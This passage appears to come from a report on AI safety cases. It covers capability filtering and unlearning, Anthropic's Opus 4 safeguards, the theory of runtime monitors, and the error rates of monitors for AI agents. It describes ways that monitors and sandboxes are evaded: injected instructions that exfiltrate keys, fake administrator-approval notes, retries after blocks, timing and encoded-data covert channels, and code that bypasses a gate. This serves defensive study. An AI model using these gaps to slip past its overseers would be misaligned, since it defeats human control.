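A single success proves that the model has a skill, but even many failures only put a statistical bound on its chance of success, and only for attempts like those the testers made. The AI Security Institute concludes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. The argument is much stronger for a model that fails every easy exercise than for one that falls just short of the threshold.

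A developer can strengthen the argument by explaining why the skill should be missing. If the model was never trained on text about a subject, its failure on tests of that subject is less surprising and less likely to be an artefact of the tests. Such an explanation also partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases rest on having found nothing wrong in a finished model.

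### Never learned, removed or suppressed

A low score can have different causes. The model may never have learned the skill. It may have lost the skill through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase it. Or it may still have the skill but not show it, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain questions.

Refusal training mostly suppresses skills rather than removing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety training often adds a "wrapper" around skills that remain in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the skills themselves, but it often only suppresses them too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier studies in which a modest amount of further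 training restored, at negligible cost, what unlearning had supposedly removed.

The speed of recovery helps to tell these cases apart. Any model can learn a new subject, so recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was already there. But if a model regains a subject much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, some of the knowledge had probably survived. Rathi and Radford (2026) observed this pattern with medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. After unlearning, a model did very badly on medical text but improved steeply as soon as further training began, while models that had originally seen little medical text improved more gradually.

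### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) per model. The tests covered only knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

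The filter used technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter discarded all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

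The usual multiple-choice test is a flawed measure of this knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of a harmful subject. Neither method much reduced general knowledge.

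Filtering had a clear advantage under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a customer might do innocently, soon disabled circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

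The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models closed when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model then did well. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain much of what filtering removed.

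O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look the information up without the model, so the model would add little. Their experiment cannot show whether this is true, because they deliberately wrote questions that a layperson could easily answer from the abstract. A model that explains a paper its user cannot follow would be more worrying. Explaining the paper depends on general scientific skill, which the filter is designed not to remove.

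### What the follow-up studies found

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Documents about other subjects often contain bits of the unwanted one, and models can learn from these. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English web pages. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Both effects grew with model size.

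Rathi and Radford's comparison with unlearning is less favourable to document filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. At the largest model size, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much further training as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The two studies covered different subjects and model sizes. They also used different measures. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not apply to other subjects.

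In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
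|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the skill about 20 times as hard to restore in the largest model as filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, because restoring the skill took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on.

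Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that work with protein sequences instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The larger models became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing time. They also estimate that someone could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

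That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues think data could be the bottleneck, because the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. How much protection this gives depends on the subject. An attacker would not have to create data on viral proteins, which existed before Maiwald and colleagues filtered it out, or any other data a developer removes from public sources.

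Filtering supports different claims depending on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them and doesn't let customers retrain the model, the model lacks the filtered knowledge unless someone supplies it in a prompt or through a tool. This argument relies on missing authority as well as missing skill, because users must be unable to change the model. If the developer publishes the weights, filtering only makes the skill harder to acquire, and the claim that the model cannot do harm in any realistic setting becomes difficult to defend.

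*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al., 2026) describes a training method that concentrates each sensitive skill in a separate module, which the developer can remove before release. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering the training data, and far better than filtering when only part of the data had labels. An inspector could check whether a module is present, as with a tool, but would still need tests to tell whether the skill is gone.

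All of these methods target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suspect that filtering fails for tendencies that require no precise facts, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

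### From inability to safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without arguing that it was unable to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This ability is a capability threshold in the company's policy, and a model that reaches it needs stronger protection. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested.

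Anthropic applied the stronger protection to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". As in a safety case, the burden of proof was on the claim that the system is safe. If the rule had required safeguards only after tests had proved the danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without them.

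The new safeguards included classifiers that block certain answers, later review of conversations, and rewards for people who report ways around the protections. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the weights. An argument from safeguards needs this security because a stolen copy of the model could be run without the classifiers, whereas a skill the model lacks is missing from every copy.

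Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4 still relied partly on inability. The company had to determine that the model did not need the next, stricter level of protection. It also reasoned that some tricks for getting past the safeguards weaken the model so much that its answers would be of little use to an attacker. The AI Security Institute expects claims of inability to remain in most safety cases. For instance, a safeguard against misuse by people is convincing only if the model can't cause the harm on its own initiative.

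Other developers reported similar concerns in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it had decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind as warning that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach a critical level within months.

Better tests have not resolved the uncertainty. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of its quick tests but the science of evaluation could not establish whether they had crossed the threshold. The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling out this capability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so it published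 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. It also predicts that control arguments will become hard to justify, because they assume a red team can find attacks at least as good as the system's own. Only trustworthiness arguments would then remain.

### A predictor without goals

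In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would have extensive knowledge but lack goals. It would be designed to describe the world accurately rather than change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Lacking a goal is different from lacking a skill or authority. Scientist AI might well know how to carry out a cyberattack, but the safety argument is that it would have no inclination to do so. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is closer to trustworthiness than to inability. It is also hard to support with the evidence described so far, because filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies, and a test that finds no goals has the same weakness as a test that finds no skill.

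Even if the predictor really has no goals, a short program could use its answers to pursue one. The program would ask which action would most probably bring about a certain result, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The combined system would pursue that result with all of the predictor's knowledge. The program supplies the missing goal, much as an abstract in the prompt supplied the knowledge that a filtered model lacked. Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of models inside such software because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker and a chatbot together.

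A safety case for Scientist AI would therefore have to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. A developer that controls this software can inspect it to show that no program turns answers into actions. The developer cannot show this if customers can send the predictor unlimited questions and act on the replies, and the model's lack of goals is then weak evidence about what the whole system will do.

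Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the predictor as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Having no goals would be a reason to trust the predictor's estimates, since it would have no motive to let a harmful action through, but the estimates could still be wrong.

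## What monitors can enforce and how often they miss

The safety case for version B of the office assistant depends on its monitor stopping every email that carries customer data out of the company. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends first on the rule's form. Some rules are impossible for any monitor to enforce, however good its judgement. A few lines of code can enforce others without error, provided the monitor sees every relevant action. A monitor can also apply rules about what a message means, but it will sometimes be wrong.

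### Stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and ends the run when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and security kernels work this way. Such a mechanism cannot look ahead, and it sees only the run in front of it. Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

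1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which means every violation shows up at some finite point in a run. Schneider proved that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

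One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism only has to record whether a read has happened. It allows everything before the first read, and afterwards it stops the program at any attempt to send. A similar rule for version B would bar the assistant from sending anything to an outside address once it has opened a customer record. The monitor could enforce this without interpreting the content of any message.

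Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who writes in eventually gets a reply. However long a customer has waited, a reply may still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a 24-hour deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because ending the run does not produce a reply or, as Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) point out in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, stop real time from passing.

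Monitors also cannot enforce rules about averages across runs. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the example of an average execution time of three seconds. The same limit applies to a claim that fewer than one run in a thousand causes harm. Tests can support that claim, but a monitor cannot guarantee it by inspecting one run at a time.

The theorem also matters for version B's top claim, that no customer data leaves the company. In its strictest reading, the claim means that outsiders can infer nothing about the data from what the assistant sends. If the assistant writes "see you at three" to a supplier, the message reveals nothing as long as the assistant would have written it whatever the customer records contained, but it leaks data if the assistant chose the hour to encode those records, as version A's assistant could with meeting times. No monitor can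 tell these cases apart from a single run, because it can't observe what the assistant would have written with other records.

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter policy that rules them out. The ban on sending anything after opening a customer record is one such policy, and it also blocks many harmless messages. In the extreme case, a monitor can satisfy any safety property by blocking everything.

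### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor gains if it can suppress single actions and insert new ones as well as end a run. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. For them, good enforcement requires that everything that gets past the monitor obeys the rule (soundness), and that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning (transparency).

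Bauer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a program tries to take apples, the monitor holds back that action. If the program then pays, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the sale. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to either stop it when the program tries to take the apples or let the program take them with no guarantee of payment.

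Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program can attempt its actions in any order and the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before looking at the next. Under these conditions, the monitor can't hold an action back to see what follows, because the run might turn out to be valid. It can enforce more if it is allowed to delay actions or if certain runs are known to be impossible.

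What a monitor can enforce therefore depends partly on which actions can wait. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to decide at once cannot enforce the rule, because nobody can take the payment back. Most emails can wait a few minutes, which helps version B. But if the assistant emails a customer a question and needs the answer to continue, holding the email delays the task.

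*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that write software. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and every file change or network request must pass a monitor at the machine's boundary. A written policy names the sources the operator trusts. The monitor releases actions the policy allows, refuses those it forbids and holds many of the rest. While an action is held, the agent continues with a copy of the files or a stand-in reply. A second language model later reviews what happened and decides whether to release the held actions.

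In one example, the agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Legitimate guides often include such scripts, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. The monitor keeps the script out of the real project, but the script runs in the agent's copy and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the second model discards the script.

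KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything not approved under the policy, instead of holding actions and judging them later, stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. In these tests, the monitor checked simulated tool calls instead of a real virtual machine's traffic, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once.

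Holding the agent's actions worked less well on a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with KAIROS, compared with a published 55.5% for an undefended agent. Later steps often depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

Hempel and colleagues also tested CaMeL, which restricts an agent to a program written before it sees any untrusted material. CaMeL let through 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of the AgentDojo tasks, whereas its designers had reported 77%. The two tests differ, and in the newer one nobody was available to approve blocked actions. Still, withholding authority from an agent may reduce its usefulness more than the designers reported.

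### A guarantee that holds for any model

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's website. The agent has to be able to attack, but only the right target and only in approved ways. The operator therefore writes a contract, and the monitor allows an effect, such as a network request, only if it passes five checks:

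- The target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- Enough of the budget remains, for example of a total of 10,000 requests.
- Any data that the request is declared to carry goes to an approved destination.

Suppose a page on the client's site redirects the agent to a similar-looking domain that belongs to someone else. The monitor allows the request for the page but denies the request to the other domain. If the page contains hidden instructions to send the agent's findings to an attacker, the monitor denies that request too. It can do so without recognising the instructions as an attack because the attacker's address is out of scope.

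The enforcement theorem fits on one line:

`Run_C(P) ⊨ C, for every finite P`

Here P is any sequence of effects the agent might propose, `Run_C(P)` is the part the monitor lets through, and `⊨ C` means that this part satisfies the contract C. The proof is an induction much like the one behind Rushby's condition. The monitor adds an effect to the run only if the contract permits it given what has already happened, so the result holds whatever the model intends. David and colleagues verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

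The mathematics is simple, and a safety case that uses the theorem has to do most of its work on the assumptions. David and colleagues call the main one the Effect Observability Assumption. Every relevant effect must correspond to an event that the monitor sees, and the monitor must decide before the effect occurs. This includes complete mediation, the condition that every relevant action passes through the checking component before it takes effect. Applying the theorem to a real system requires several things:

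- The monitor receives a correct description of each effect.
- No effect can bypass the monitor or go ahead after a denial.
- The software that labels data flows reports every flow that the contract is supposed to govern.
- The monitor's code is correct, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The contract expresses what the operator actually wants.

A correct description of what a request does can be hard to obtain. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system may detect a connection but not whether the request reads or changes data. The monitor has to be placed where the request is still readable. New tools' actions must also pass through the monitor, since no program can vet every possible tool in advance.

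*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) adds that the guarantee holds only if the monitor checks and releases actions one at a time and blocks them when it fails. Suppose version B may send at most 100 outside messages a day and has sent 99. If the monitor checks two new messages at once, it may count each as the hundredth and release both. If the monitor crashes and the mail system keeps sending messages, the limit is no longer guaranteed.

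Ferrando also separates attempted actions from completed ones. If a monitor treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it may block every later message, including harmless ones. Erasing the monitor's memory after each block would be worse, because that might delete the record of a withdrawn approval. The monitor should keep the attempt on record but judge the next message by the effects that actually occurred.

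The theorem of David and colleagues does not cover several kinds of harm. An agent could signal to an outsider through the delays between permitted requests. A malicious agent and an honest one may take exactly the same actions, so the monitor cannot enforce a rule about intent. It also cannot ensure that the agent eventually does its job.

For version B, the most serious gap is the content of messages. The contract for website testing describes a network request by its destination, method and size, but not its text. If emails were described in a similar way, an appointment confirmation would look identical to an email of the same length, sent to the same customer, that listed another customer's debts.

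Ferrando proves that an exact monitor is possible only if any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same decision. Two emails of the same length to the same customer may require different decisions, so version B's monitor has to read them. David and colleagues put such checks in a separate layer with no guarantee, and they give no figures for how well it works.

### Monitors that judge meaning

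A monitor that interprets text can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Many monitors give each action a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless actions.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic statistical result, to find the best possible trade-off between miss rate and false-block rate. For any miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that a monitor can achieve with the information it has, and these pairs of rates form a frontier. A monitor reaches the frontier by calculating how many times more common each observation is among harmful actions than among harmless ones, and blocking the observations with the highest ratios first.

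Imagine a monitor that sorts emails into three groups:

| Score | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Medium | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| Low | 1% | 90% | about 0.01 |

Blocking only the high scores gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. If the company also blocks medium scores, the miss rate falls to 1% but the false-block rate rises to 10%. Blocking all the high scores and a random half of the medium scores gives 5.5% for both. No rule based on these scores can bring both rates down to 1%.

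Adding a wrapper, such as a second check or a vote among several rules, doesn't help if it uses the same scores. Any such wrapper still blocks some share of the high, medium and low scores, and the frontier already covers every such combination.

The result depends on what counts as the same information. A second model that reads the whole email has more information than the score contains, so it may well improve on the first monitor. But no number of models reading the same email can do better than the best possible reading of it. To go further, the monitor needs information that isn't in the email, such as which customer owns the recipient's address. Holding an action back can also provide new information. In the planted-script example, KAIROS could judge the script by what it did, which nobody could observe when the agent first proposed to install it.

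More information helps only if the monitor uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and wording. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, so the user had not authorised that call. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When the judge was also shown where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1% of pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model in 50%.

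### Error rates on a fixed set of tests

Ray also gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attackers' goal higher than a randomly chosen user task ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. The judges saw only the instructions, so a monitor with the full context might do better.

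Ray then set each judge's threshold on half of the examples, aiming to guarantee a chosen maximum miss rate, and measured the errors on the other half. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. With a target of 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of the ordinary tasks. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that it met the target.

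These results probably make the judges look worse than they are. To guarantee a miss rate from a small sample, the method counts one more miss than it observed. Half of the sample contained only 17 or 18 harmful examples, so the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee was about 1/19, or 5.3%. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything to meet the 5% target. The 10% target allowed no observed misses, which helps to explain the many false blocks. A developer who wants to guarantee a low miss rate this way needs many more harmful examples.

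Monitors also miss more when someone tries to deceive them. A short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

### Blocking changes what happens next

The frontier describes a single decision and assumes that blocking doesn't affect what the agent proposes. In practice, agents often respond to a block. If the monitor blocks an email, version B's assistant might give up, rewrite it, or split its contents between two emails.

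Ray proves that tests without blocking cannot show what a system will do after a block. The proof compares two systems that behave identically unless someone blocks their first action. After a block, one proposes something harmless, while the other may propose another harmful action.

Suppose that one in ten first actions is harmful, and that after a block the persistent system proposes a second action, which is harmful half the time. The monitor cannot distinguish harmful from harmless actions, so it can prevent all harm only by blocking every action that might be harmful. In the system that gives up, it has to block only the first action, so it blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run. In the persistent system it has to block both actions, and the average rises to 1.4. A developer who had only recordings of unblocked runs could not tell which figure applied.

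Ray therefore also tested monitors while an agent was working. The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and each condition included 949 runs with planted attacks.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller monitor stopped most of the attacks, but Ray attributes this to excessive blocking. The larger monitor interfered much less, but its effect on attacks may have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks even without a monitor, so the results may not carry over to more capable agents.

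A separate comparison matched runs with and without a monitor on 389 attack cases. With the smaller monitor, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but five succeeded that had failed without it. For the larger monitor, the figures were 29 and 22, too close to conclude that it helped (p = 0.40). Ray takes the new successes as evidence that blocking sends the agent down different paths, some of which end in an attack. A test that only counts how many harmful actions a monitor flags in old recordings would not detect this.

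A monitor can partly compensate by using the history of the run. Ray calculated the loss from false blocks in a simple mathematical model of an agent that may try again after a block, with the risk of harm held to 5%. The loss was 1.137 units with a fixed threshold, 0.863 with a monitor that used only the current score and step, and 0.551 with one that used the whole history. The size of the gain is specific to this model, but the result suggests that a monitor should treat a retry differently from a first attempt.

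### When harmful requests are rare

Misuse classifiers, such as those Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4, are monitors meant to detect attempts to use a model for harm. Nearly everything they process is harmless, so even a very low false-block rate matters.

Suppose that a developer receives one million requests and ten of them are harmful. The classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9.9 harmful requests on average and block about 1,000 harmless ones. The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is:

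`π(1 − m) / [π (1 − m) + (1 − π) f]`

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, m is the miss rate, and f is the false-block rate. With the numbers above, the result is just under 1%, so about 99 out of 100 alarms are false even though both error rates sound excellent.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the classifier only withholds an answer, a thousand unnecessary refusals in a million requests may be acceptable. If the developer closes the user's account after each alarm, it will punish a hundred innocent people for every guilty one. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they will need about 84 hours to find ten harmful requests, and they may well start to assume that every alarm is false.

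Reducing the miss rate to zero would catch only one more harmful request per ten million requests. Reducing the false-block rate to 0.01% would cut false alarms to about 100 per million requests, but only one alarm in 11 would be correct. The false-block rate would have to be about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be correct.

The false-block rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate. Since almost all ordinary requests are harmless, a developer can run the classifier on a large sample of them and have people check what it blocks. The few harmful requests the classifier missed are hard to find among the many it allowed, so developers have to estimate the miss rate largely from attacks written by red teams. If a classifier catches all of 300 independent test attacks, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but real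 attackers may use other kinds.

A published miss rate and false-block rate support a safety case only if they come from the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. A classifier can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false blocks by blocking nothing. If a developer measured misses at a strict threshold and false blocks at a lenient one, the classifier would not achieve both published rates at any single threshold.

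Ray recommends that developers report the miss rate and false-block rate at which a monitor will operate, the data they used to set its threshold, and whether an agent can tell that the monitor has blocked it. Ray gives an example target of a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-block rate of at most 10%. A misuse classifier with that false-block rate could wrongly block 100,000 requests in a million. The same rate might be tolerable for Version B if it sends only 50 emails a day, because a member of staff could review the five or so harmless emails that the monitor held back.

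## Cases between absence and monitoring

Suppose the company gives version A of the office assistant an email tool after all, but puts a gate in front of it that refuses every call. The assistant still cannot send email, so a safety case could describe this as missing authority. It could equally describe it as monitoring, because a running component checks each call and stops it. Several common safeguards are ambiguous in this way, and three questions help to work out what evidence they need:

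1. If someone deleted the mechanism, would the harm become possible?
2. Does the mechanism have to judge content, or does it only apply a fixed rule?
3. When the mechanism breaks, does it leave the harm blocked or open?

The original version A has no email tool, so it has no monitor to delete and no messages to judge, and a crash does not create a tool. Version B is the opposite case because it depends on a monitor that has to judge what each message says. Deleting the monitor would let every message out, and a wrong judgement can release customer data.

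Six mechanisms fall somewhere in between. Deleting any of them would normally make the harm possible, but they differ in other respects.

| Mechanism | Judges content? | What a failure leaves | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that refuses every call to one tool | No | Blocked if calls can only go through the gate, open if the software skips a broken gate | Inspection for other routes to the same effect, a test that crashes the gate |
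| Network that blocks all outbound traffic | No | Blocked if a separate device carries the traffic, open if the agent's machine can start without its rules | A list of every exit, attempts to send data out |
| Sandbox | No | Blocked or open, depending on a setting | Records that it started and what it covers, attempts to escape |
| Type checker that rejects code before it runs | No | Blocked if it crashes, open if it accepts unsafe code | Proof that its rules are sound, inspection to show that no code runs unchecked |
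| Tool withdrawn once the agent reads untrusted text | No, but someone must decide which sources are untrusted | Blocked if all calls stop, open if the monitor misses a read | Review of those decisions, proof that the withdrawal comes early enough |
| Model trained to refuse | Yes | Open | Miss rates under attack, or an argument that the model is trustworthy |

### Inherent, passive and active safety

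Process engineers have long distinguished between removing a hazard and guarding against it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz compares three protections against fire. Water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer solution is to use a material that does not burn.

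Kletz's principle is that "what you don't have, can't leak". The chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate product, convenient but not essential to store. Many companies drastically reduced their stocks of such chemicals afterwards. For an AI agent, a rough equivalent of the stored chemical is a password it holds all year for a task it performs once a month.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave stricter definitions in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). An inherent safety characteristic eliminates a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design, and cannot fail. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in an accident. A passive component works without external power, signals or forces, but can still break. Every other component is active. A component is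 fail-safe for a particular failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition, but the same component may be dangerous after a different failure.

Some systems are partly active and partly passive. For example, some control rods fall into a reactor under gravity, without power, but a signal has to release them. The IAEA puts these rods in its lowest category of passive systems. It also warns that passive systems are not necessarily reliable, and that active systems can allow more precise control.

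These terms apply only partly to software. A computer with no network hardware is inherently safe against sending data over a network, but most other absences in software depend on something running. Version A cannot use the mail program's password because the operating system keeps the two programs' memory apart, and it cannot send mail without a password because the mail server requires one. In the IAEA's terms, both protections are active. The memory protection is fail-safe with respect to a power cut, which stops the assistant along with the operating system, but not with respect to a bug that lets one program read another's memory.

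*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) shows how close software can come to physical separation. One example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. One component connects to the computer and another to the network. Two channels link them, one through the encryption unit and one through a "censor" that applies rigid checks to the unencrypted message headers. There must be no other channel. If each component sits in its own box, an inspector can confirm this by checking the cables. To run them all on one processor, Rushby proposes a separation kernel, which gives each component an environment indistinguishable from a machine of its own.

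An inspector can't see the channels inside a processor, so Rushby looks for hidden ones by cutting the permitted ones. Two programs communicate through a shared object that one writes and the other reads. Rushby replaces this object with two separate objects, one for each program, and tries to prove that the programs are now isolated. If they are, the permitted channels were the only ones. This is strong evidence that hidden channels are absent, but it depends on the kernel and the processor working as described. A fault in either could connect programs that would stay isolated on separate machines.

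Software is also easier to change than a chemical plant. In a 2012 overview for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Hendershot describes inherent safety as so fundamental to a design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process itself. But an administrator can often restore a missing software tool by editing one line of a settings file. The IAEA advises against calling a whole nuclear plant "inherently safe" without qualification, and repeats the advice in its 2023 guide, *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*. The same caution suits AI systems, so a safety case should specify which hazard is absent and what mechanism keeps it absent.

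### Fixed rules that fail open

A gate that refuses every call to the email tool does not interpret messages, so it has no miss rate of the kind version B's monitor has. Its weaknesses are in the surrounding software. *Agenra* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls against written rules, uses ordinary Python objects to keep the agent away from the rules, but these objects do not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same process might therefore get around the gate, even if the rules are correct.

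Sandboxes have a similar problem with coverage. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that both limits are necessary. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and Anthropic notes that the agent's file tools and some extensions run outside it. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too.

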